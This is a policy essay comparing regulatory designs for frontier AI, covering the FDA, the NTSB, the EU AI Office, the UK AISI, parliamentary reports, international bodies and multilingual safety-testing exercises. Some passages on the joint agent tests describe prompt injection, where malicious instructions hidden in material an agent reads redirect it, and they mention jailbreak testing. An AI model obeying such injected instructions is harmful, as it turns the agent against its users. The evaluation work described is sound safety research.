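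The legal scholar Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, compares the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with other agencies and favours an AI regulator with several members, perhaps five. He sees a good argument in principle for making it independent, to reduce political pressure, but thinks recent Supreme Court decisions make it unlikely that Congress has the authority to do so. The president could instead promise publicly to remove members only for good cause, though no court would enforce the promise. President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025.

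### A medicines agency that reviews and decides

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence on a new drug and decides whether companies may sell it. Companies do most of the testing, but FDA staff check the data and inspect trial sites.

In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. The law then allowed a drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept sending the application back, which restarted the 60-day period. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application a few months later. If Kelsey had worked for an advisory institute, she would have had to convince another agency within the 60 days. The American AI plan that the Institute for Security and Technology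 (2026) criticised in June has a similar time limit, but the evaluator would have no power to stop the clock.

The FDA's approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, also shows how an agency can rely on its own evidence. In November 2020 the FDA asked eleven outside advisers whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was unsure. The FDA approved it the following June on the different ground that it reduced plaques in the brain. Congressional investigators later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen, and had prepared the advisers' briefing document with the company.

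Yet outsiders could see much of the problem at the time, because the FDA had published its own statistical reviewer's objections. A combined agency can protect its evidence by keeping reviewers and decision-makers in separate offices and publishing the reviewers' work. That costs less than a second institution, although the same leadership still promotes staff in both offices.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six ways of governing AI against standards from political theory. The six include the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices, the British institute, the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary commitments. The accountability standard requires an overseer to be able to see what a company did, demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost rates the FDA strong on this standard because it does all three. An institute without the power to impose consequences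 cannot meet the standard on its own, however good its tests are.

As Rost says, the FDA can order recalls of medical devices under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but manufacturers carry out nearly all recalls voluntarily. Rost's paper also treats voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems, which was already an overstatement in 2026. The EU's duties had applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's disclosure law had applied since January 2026.

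Rost also made every rating alone, and acknowledges that another analyst could reach different conclusions. A bigger problem with copying the FDA is that it mostly reviews narrow software, which may be easier to regulate than frontier AI. About three quarters of the more than 1,250 AI devices it had authorised were for radiology, and none used generative AI. Rost accepts that the six cases can't show whether frontier AI is harder to govern because it is more capable or because the institutions around it are weaker.

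### An air-crash investigator that only recommends

The National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because its investigators might have to blame the department or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The board can demand records and examine wreckage, but the FAA decides whether to order the changes the board recommends.

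The National Transportation Safety Board's independence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proved valuable after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the board reported that existing data showed 15,214 close approaches between planes and helicopters near the airport in just over three years. The FAA could have noticed the pattern before the crash, and it would have had less reason to publicise that if it had been investigating itself. The board recommended closing part of the helicopter route, and the FAA did so within days.

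The FAA has been much slower when a remedy was expensive. In July 1996, vapour in a fuel tank ignited and a TWA jumbo jet exploded off New York, killing all 230 people on board. That December the board recommended ways to keep explosive vapour out of tanks. The FAA did not require airlines to install such protection until 2008. AI developers release and replace several generations of frontier models in far less time.

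A combined agency might have moved faster, but that is far from certain, because the FAA hesitated largely over cost and a combined agency would have faced the same cost. The delay is stronger evidence for setting deadlines on decisions than for merging the agencies.

Neither the board nor AISI can order changes, but the board can legally compel companies to give it evidence, while AISI has to ask. People arguing over separation tend to overlook this difference. A government can keep a tester out of enforcement and still give it a legal right to the evidence it needs.

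### The EU's combined office

The EU's AI Office is the main trial of combining testing and enforcement for frontier AI in one body. Araujo and colleagues describe its mandate as much broader and stronger than those of the first safety institutes. One office may need fewer scarce experts than two. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, identifies people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource apart from access, but it still recommends separating several functions, including writing safety specifications. A country that follows that advice needs testers in one body and enough experts in the other to understand their work, and both bodies will recruit from the same small pool.

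The AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to tell whether it acts on its findings faster than two separate bodies would. It is also part of the European Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies the Office would test are based. In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American firms. A tester inside the Commission could come under pressure to delay an awkward finding until trade talks ended. An outside institute could at least finish its report, and officials who ignored it would have to explain why.

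### Two parliamentary reports

Britain now has to choose between these designs. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee praises AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It believes that a government answerable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable, drawing on expert research.

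The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Sorting them by who would have to do most to close them shows roughly how much improved testing could achieve without new powers.

| Gap | Who would mainly have to fill it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Ministers and Parliament |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Parliament, on the testers' behalf |
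| No independent verification of safety claims | Testers |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | A regulator, with testers' help |
| No proof of safety before release | A regulator, with testers' help |
| No compulsory incident reporting | A regulator |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A regulator |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | A regulator, with testers' help |
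| Weak liability and redress | Parliament and the courts |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Parliament and the courts |

Testers could fill only one of the ten gaps largely by themselves, and even then they would need access. A bigger budget for AISI would leave most of the gaps unfilled. Five of the ten require a body that can give companies orders.

The committee thinks no single approach would be enough. Alongside targeted legislation, it suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also warns that the government cannot manage AI safety without the right skills. A regulator separate from AISI would need those skills too, because if it could not follow AISI's evidence, it would either approve whatever AISI approved or stall.

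The campaign group ControlAI would avoid that problem by turning AISI into the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards. One body would then have the expertise and the powers from the start. But AISI would have to learn to run inspections, hearings and appeals while keeping pace with new models, and its scientists might spend much of their time preparing evidence for court. A sudden change of role could also damage AISI's access to talent and the voluntary cooperation it has relied on, which the committee wants to protect.

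The government had not formally replied to the committee by early December, and it normally has two months to do so. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, took questions from senior MPs, including Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham set out four principles: humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve good ends. He suggested that the experts might work inside the laboratories, and Byrne replied that the principles echoed the committee's report.

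The government's statements reflect the report's aims more than its remedies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), issued the same day as the report, offers AI companies AISI's help with independent evaluation and asks them to be transparent. It announces a Cabinet committee on AI and cites another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but does not mention a regulator or a right of access to models. Before the report came out, the AI minister wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)), so it has at least not ruled out a regulator.

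A second committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, focuses on different harms. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) calls for an AI bill and a new regulator to protect equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that harm ethnic minorities most, tools that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and facial recognition in public places. Several existing regulators cover parts of this, but none coordinates the others, and people can be left unprotected.

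The committee also objects that developers can pass legal liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even though these users often have less chance of spotting a fault. The new body would cover the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). The committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions, as reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026).

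The harms that worry the two committees require very different kinds of evidence. AISI could tell a regulator whether a model helps people make weapons, but ministers have said that deciding what counts as bias or discrimination is not central to its work. A human rights regulator would therefore have to test products itself or hire others to do it. A combined body makes sense for human rights harms because the tests depend heavily on how an employer or prison uses the software, which a regulator can inspect on site. AISI already has the testers for weapons and loss of control, so it would be cheaper to give it a right of access and create a separate enforcer that must respond to its findings.

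One regulator could handle harms from both frontier models and unfair software, using two sources of evidence. But urgent warnings about frontier models might delay its work on complaints about unfair software, or thousands of those complaints might overwhelm the few staff who understood frontier models.

### An institute without a statute

AISI has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its remit without a vote in Parliament. Critics call this insecure, and AISI's history partly supports them. In its founding document, the UK government raised concerns about AI's effects on jobs, unaccountable power in a few hands, and the loss of trust in society, as well as security. AISI's early tests also covered effects on people and society.

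After the institute changed its name in February 2025, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee on 24 February that the new name better reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. According to a ministerial statement of the same day (Parallel Parliament, 2025), AISI had "always focused on" these priorities.

That is partly true, since weapons and cyberattacks were central from the start. AISI also continued its wider work, and its trends report at the end of 2025 still covered political persuasion and people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. The new name narrowed the institute's stated purpose more than its research. But ministers made the change without a vote in Parliament, and they could make a larger one the same way.

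Ministers could also drop plans to put AISI on a more secure footing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports of a bill that would make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. In January 2025 the government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult on it shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

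Ministers' emphasis had changed by July, when an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers and Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use. In October a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions, and Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described AISI's commitment to research. The following April, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, defined AISI's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions and, like Clark and Lloyd, did not promise it new powers.

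In July 2026 the government abolished the department that housed AISI. When de Zoete and Burnikell published their letter to the prime minister at the end of November, AISI's website still listed the institute as part of that department. The error is minor, but an institute created by statute would at least have a fixed legal home.

A statute gives less protection than its supporters sometimes suggest. In January 2025 British ministers pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, an independent regulator established by statute, because they wanted it to do more for economic growth. Parliament can also write a bad remit, and a detailed one would soon go out of date. AISI could hire quickly and change its tests as models changed partly because no law prescribed its methods.

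A short act could leave the methods to AISI and protect in law only what ministers or companies might be tempted to take away. It could state the institute's purpose, give it the right to access models before release, let its directors publish findings without a minister's approval, and require a public reply to serious warnings. Ministers could still choose its leaders and cut its budget, but they would need Parliament's approval to change its purpose.

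## How international bodies set norms they cannot enforce

An act of Parliament could settle what AISI may do in Britain, but it could not make other governments run the same tests or accept AISI's results. Governments try to agree on these matters through international bodies that cannot punish anyone who ignores them. Some of these bodies compile evidence, others write principles or collect reports from companies, and one develops common test methods. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty.

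| Body | Who takes part | Recent output | What a state risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | More than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations back it | Second full report, February 2026 | Knowing less than other governments |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | First members took their seats in 2026 | Criticism at the UN |
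| OECD AI principles | The 38 OECD members, the EU and some others | Guidance for companies on dealing with harms, February 2026 | Unflattering comparisons with its peers |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7, with a wider group of more than 50 countries | Companies' published answers to a questionnaire | Little, since the process is aimed at companies |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | First meeting scheduled for July 2026 | Less influence on texts that others may later quote |
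| International network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU | First guidance on good practice, July 2026 | Test results that other institutes may not trust |
| Council of Europe convention | Any state that ratifies it, if it is eligible | Open for signature since September 2024 | Questions from the other parties, if it has ratified |

### Shared evidence

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Stephen Clare, one of its two lead writers, said at a panel in February that it tries to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science (Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026). More than 30 experts write its sections, and hundreds of people review them.

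The comparison with the IPCC is imperfect. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to dispute the text afterwards. The AI report's writers decide its content themselves, so they can publish faster and more frankly, but no government has agreed to their conclusions. The United States backed the first full report in January 2025 but not the second, and it faced no obvious consequences for withdrawing its support.

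The UN's panel has a broader mandate from governments. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can come from the same country. They must produce an annual summary of the evidence, but they may not tell governments what to do or cover military AI.

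### Principles and company reports

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Non-members such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore have also signed up to them. The principles are general, such as that AI systems should be robust and that people should be able to challenge decisions that harm them. The OECD can publish comparisons of what countries have done to apply the principles, but it cannot order any country to do more.

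In 2023, through the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Its eleven actions include testing models before release and reporting on their limits. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire for companies to explain how they follow the code, and about twenty organisations published answers that spring. The OECD does not audit the answers, so readers learn only what companies are willing to claim in public, though this is more than some companies had disclosed before.

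The UN's Global Dialogue is open to every member state. The General Assembly scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and asked the chairs to summarise each one instead of having member states negotiate a joint text. Some organisations wanted the Dialogue to do much more. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that it work towards a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", with a common framework, developed with the UN panel's help, for evaluating frontier models. CIPESA, an African digital rights organisation, called for a shared public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use.

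### What the joint tests found

The international network of institutes does the most technical work. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has published three joint testing exercises aimed mainly at improving test methods. The first compared how different institutes tested the same model, the second covered safety in different languages, and the third covered agents.

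#### The 2024 pilot

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes a pilot that the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran in October and November 2024. Each institute gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, the same set of school mathematics problems. The American institute measured accuracy of 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%.

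The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that the gap came from how their software extracted the final answer and from limits on how much the model could write while reasoning, rather than from any difference in the model's mathematical ability. Singapore's figure rose to 96.2% after the corrections.

Testers in Britain, Singapore and the United States got different scores for the same model on a reading test, and debugging could not remove the differences. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The Americans spent more time on their instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. All three scores were correct for the method used, but a law covering models that score above 80 would have applied to this one only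 under the American test.

#### Ten languages

Nine members took part in the second exercise, in 2025, and the United States did not contribute to the main report. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

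Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, though, the models did worse in English than in several other languages. On average, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Each result came from a single run, and most languages had few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

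The more useful finding came from having a third language model judge each answer as well. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and it often passed answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. An institute that relied on automated marking alone would have overstated the models' safety.

Translation caused problems that software could not fix. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer was legal there.

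#### Agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. The same nine members took part, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without naming the models. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. That work covered English and eight other languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

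In the fraud and leak tests, one model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. These rates were much lower than in the earlier chat tests, though the models and tasks were different. The automated judges also did worse at judging agents than chat. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%.

Each model was tested on only 156 tasks per language. The stronger model passed 57.1% in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of 9.7 percentage points. If the two sets of results were independent, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 11 points. The real margin may be smaller because the tasks were translations of each other, but the observed gap is weak evidence that the model is less safe in Farsi.

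The Farsi results also show that a model can score well on safety because it is less capable. When attackers hid malicious instructions in material that an agent read during a harmless task, both models resisted them better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team looked more closely and concluded that the models were less able to carry out the instructions in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

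For the cyber tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks and varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no extra successes. Raising the randomness of the output worsened one model's performance but not the other's, though the report's detailed analysis and summary differ on which model it was. Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

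#### From the exercises to guidance

By early 2026 the members had agreed that evaluators should publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test, state how uncertain the results are, and check performance across languages, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They had not agreed on how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities. The guidance they completed in July covers many of the problems from the pilot, including the settings used to run a model and the criteria for scoring its answers. AISI says the next round of guidance will focus on agents. A companion paper from the French institute advises evaluators who are short of time to start by asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

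The network has mostly compared methods in less sensitive areas. None of its three exercises tested an unreleased model or examined whether models could help with biological weapons, where a difference between institutes would matter most. Governments may compare such results in private, but they have good reasons to keep those tests secret even from allies. They also have their own interests in the network. In February NIST (2026) said the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

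### A treaty with weak supervision

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law creates legal duties, unlike everything above. A state that ratifies it must ensure that public bodies respect human rights when they use AI, and give people a way to complain about serious violations. The United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU have signed, but signing only shows that they intend to ratify. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to come into force, which had not happened by the end of 2025.

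The convention also gives states a lot of discretion. They can apply its rules directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies in other ways. They can exempt activities that protect national security, and national defence is outside its scope. Much research and development is also exempt, so the convention would do little about a frontier model that a company has not yet released.

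A conference of the parties supervises the convention. Each state must report its actions to the conference within two years and periodically after that. It must also set up some form of independent oversight at home. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it cannot fine a state, and the convention gives people no new right to complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The convention's force depends mainly on national courts and the laws each parliament passes.

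### How an unenforced norm gains force

A norm without penalties can still bind companies if other institutions adopt it and use their own powers to enforce it. For example, the network's advice that evaluators should publish their test settings might gain force this way.

A technical standards body would first turn the advice into precise requirements, such as a list of settings to record and a format for recording them. Companies could then be certified against the standard. Trade law gives states some reason to use such standards, because World Trade Organization members have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

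A legislature could copy a requirement from an international standard into law or refer to the standard. Copying is attractive because the drafting is already done and companies prefer to follow one rule in many countries. The OECD's definition of an AI system, revised in 2023, spread this way. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both use very similar wording.

Governments can use purchasing to encourage companies to follow a norm without passing a new law. A health ministry could refuse to buy a model unless the seller had published its test settings. A company could still ignore the norm, but it would lose the contract. Companies already follow Japanese ministries' guidance partly because they fear losing government business.

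Public reporting adds another kind of pressure. If a company says in its answers to the G7 questionnaire that it publishes its test settings, journalists can check, and in many countries the authorities can penalise companies for misleading customers. Breaking a voluntary promise can therefore create a legal risk, but a company can avoid this risk by promising very little.

Customers, insurers and investors may eventually expect the practice. A bank might ask every supplier for its test settings because the bank's own auditors ask for them. By then a company that leaves them out has to explain why, even in countries with no rule on the subject.

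These steps can happen in any order, and most norms probably go through only one or two of them. The more steps a norm goes through, the more its content depends on whoever adopts it. For example, a parliament can adopt the easy parts of a recommendation and leave out the rest.

### From a summit promise to Californian law

The duty to publish a safety framework has spread further than most AI norms. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions of theirs in 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Chinese, Korean and Emirati ones, promised to publish their own. They would say what level of risk they considered intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that level. Four more companies signed later.

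Clare told the panel recorded by Digital Watch that 12 companies, including all the leading developers, had published frameworks by February 2026. He added that the frameworks differed in the risks they covered and the practices they recommended. Public promises had led most of the important companies to publish frameworks without making them agree on the contents.

The promise carried no penalty in May 2024, but laws later made parts of it compulsory. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, completed in July 2025, are expected to write a framework and give it to the AI Office. California's disclosure law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and explain in it how they take international standards into account. Since January 2026, each violation of the California law could cost a company up to $1 million.

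The promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous, which could have kept a company from releasing a product, did not become law in California. The state lets each company choose its own thresholds and change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the summit, since Californian legislators could have copied the companies' existing frameworks without it. But the summit spread the practice to companies that had no framework, and it gave legislators a list of companies that had already accepted the idea. The norm also needed very few governments to adopt it, because most of the leading developers are based in California. A norm about how hospitals or employers use AI would need many more governments.

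### Duplication and rival powers

Governments duplicate a lot of work because there are so many forums. Both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report review the evidence on AI. The OECD, the G7 and the UN all discuss principles. The evaluation framework that the NYU centre proposed for the UN would overlap with much of the network's guidance. Small foreign ministries can't send someone to every meeting as large ones can, so they have to choose. Companies can also cite whichever text is least demanding for them.

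Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, defend the overlap between international forums. They compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route when one connection fails. With several forums, work can continue when one stalls, and governments can see which approaches succeed. They think it is too early to put a single global body in charge, because the technology is changing fast and countries want different things from it.

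The comparison with the internet is imperfect because a message arrives unchanged whichever route it takes, while the G7 and the UN can produce quite different versions of a rule on testing. Kerry and colleagues accept that AI raises wider policy questions than internet addresses do. Still, later events partly support their argument. The United States withdrew its backing from the International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN panel but stayed in the network of institutes, so some cooperation continued.

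Loose forums can also keep rival countries taking part. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and the India AI Impact Summit declaration in February 2026. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) counts 88 countries that signed the Indian text and more than 100 that attended the summit. It is very unlikely that so many would have signed a text that allowed foreign inspectors into their laboratories.

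That is a good argument for keeping some forums undemanding, but not all of them. As Kerry and colleagues say, the more countries a forum includes, the less they are likely to agree on. The joint tests show what a smaller group can do when its members share code. However, the network, which has learned more than any other group about comparing test results, does not include China, the second most important developer of frontier models.

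### Who designs the tests

A few rich countries lead most of this work. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that these countries and their companies set the terms, while the countries of the "Global Majority" are left to adopt the results. They use the term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that the world economy has pushed to the margins. They point out that the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act are gaining influence although most Global Majority countries had no part in writing them.

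Their argument implies that a country that turns norms into law by copying the EU's rules may lack the staff to enforce them, and may leave out harms that matter more at home. The African Union's AI strategy, which its members endorsed in 2024, lists environmental damage and the loss of indigenous knowledge among the main risks. Thirteen African countries had a national AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025, but these are mostly soft law too.

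The network's membership supports the criticism. It includes one African country and none from Latin America, and its three Asian members are all rich. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records of the joint tests to identify what each member did. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya translated and reviewed Kiswahili answers in the second exercise. In the third it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the records do not show it running a model in either exercise.

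Unequal control over the testing tools matters for the quality of the evidence as well as for fairness. The automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya had little control over the tools that were failing in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues do not claim that unequal control caused the errors, and Kiswahili would be harder for a language model anyway because there is less text to learn from. But the people best placed to notice the errors could not change the judges.

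National income does not fully explain who did what. Canada did not run any models either, according to the records, and its role was close to Kenya's. The documents do not show whether Kenya asked to run models and the leaders refused, or it chose other work. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Access would be easy to arrange for open-weight models, since an institute only needs computing power to run them.

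Another criticism, made in Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, is that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in a country whose institutions the testers never considered. Supporters of the institutes could fairly reply that a pandemic or a large cyberattack would hurt poor countries badly, so tests for these dangers serve everyone. That is a reason to keep running those tests, but it does not show that they are enough for a country where, for example, many people might use a chatbot because they cannot reach a doctor.

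The network's loose structure has helped somewhat. Kenya could join without a treaty, and its role in designing the tests grew with each exercise. Other countries are organising separately. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports on a new research network with five main projects, including multilingual tests and a classification of gender-related harms. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Okolo recommends this kind of exchange between Majority World countries and warns against relying on partnerships with large technology companies. Such networks can choose what to test, but they will find it harder to get access to unreleased models.

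Civil society groups also want more influence over the summits. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* calls for them to help set the agenda for the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, rather than just attend.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prime minister first proposed a global agreement in September, presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office outlined what the compact should contain. Its four "guardrails" match the principles Burnham gave MPs the same day: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks and good uses of AI. The outline adds, for example, that human control includes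 being able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and that good uses include science and medicine.

The guardrails differ widely in how easily a government could turn them into rules. Incident reporting needs little more than a definition, a deadline and somewhere to send reports, and California already has all three. Independent checks would raise questions that no country has fully settled about access, choice of evaluator and payment. Burnham, who fears that AI may soon improve itself with little human involvement, considers human control the most important guardrail, but there is no agreed test for it. The outline also includes no consequences for a country that breaks the agreement.

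AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. If the standards are specific enough to test against, they could start moving from technical standard to national law even if the G20 agrees only on general principles, as it did in 2019. That year its members, including China and the United States, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, with little visible effect on how companies release their models.

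The G20 is in some ways a better place for this than the network of institutes. Its members include China, India, Indonesia, Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and the African Union. But the host has a good deal of control over who takes part. In November 2025, President Trump said he would not invite South Africa, the only African country among its members, to the Miami summit. Britain could make the compact more representative by bringing South Africa back into the discussions and letting countries outside the network help write AISI's draft.

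Success will depend most on the United States and China, which have the leading developers. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. Each might accept a text on human control, which is easy to endorse, but object to outside experts examining its companies' models. The White House has already shown in its dispute with AISI over access that it wants a say in which foreigners test American models and when.

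According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. If the G20 agreed to the compact now, the EU could apply much of it through the AI Act, and California could apply the part on incidents through its disclosure law. Britain would have to pass the law it had put off or ask companies to comply voluntarily.

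## Whether international bodies should inspect and sanction

Britain's decision to seek an international agreement before passing an AI law reflects a common fear among governments. A country that regulates alone may lose business to countries that don't, and it will still suffer if a model developed abroad causes a disaster. Norms without penalties do little to solve this problem, because a government that ignores them keeps the business it has gained.

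### Why each government waits

Suppose that in each of two countries, A and B, developers' models will cause $6 billion of expected harm unless the government requires a safety review. Half of this harm falls on each country, because cyberattacks and epidemics cross borders easily. A review prevents the harm from a country's own models but costs its industry $4 billion.

| | B requires a review | B does not |
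|---|---|---|
| A requires a review | Each loses $4 billion | A loses $7 billion, B loses $3 billion |
| A does not | A loses $3 billion, B loses $7 billion | Each loses $6 billion |

Country A is $1 billion better off without a review whatever country B does, and the same is true for B. If each follows its own interest, neither has a review and each loses $6 billion, although each would lose only $4 billion if both had one. If $2 billion of business also moved from a country with a review to one without, the country with the review would lose $9 billion and the other only $1 billion.

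Sanctions can give a country a reason to require reviews when another country already does. Suppose that no business moves between countries A and B, but a country that requires reviews bars unreviewed products from its market, which costs the other country $2 billion. Once A requires reviews, B loses $4 billion if it does the same and $5 billion if it doesn't, so B is better off requiring them. A still takes a risk by going first, because it loses $7 billion for as long as B doesn't follow. A also needs to know that B's reviews are real, which is the argument for inspection.

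The example overstates the problem for laws that apply wherever a company sells its product. A developer that wants European customers cannot escape the EU's AI Act by moving abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco despite California's disclosure law, though the law requires little of them. The argument is stronger for models that companies use only internally and for open-weight models, which people can download from anywhere.

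Fear of losing business affects legislation. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, reports that France and Germany cited competitiveness when they successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted agreed minimum standards and was able to enforce them. Participating states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling that country advanced chips.

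The standards might require each country to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could then lose its licence for renting computing power to an unlicensed developer. A country too small to build its own testing agency could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

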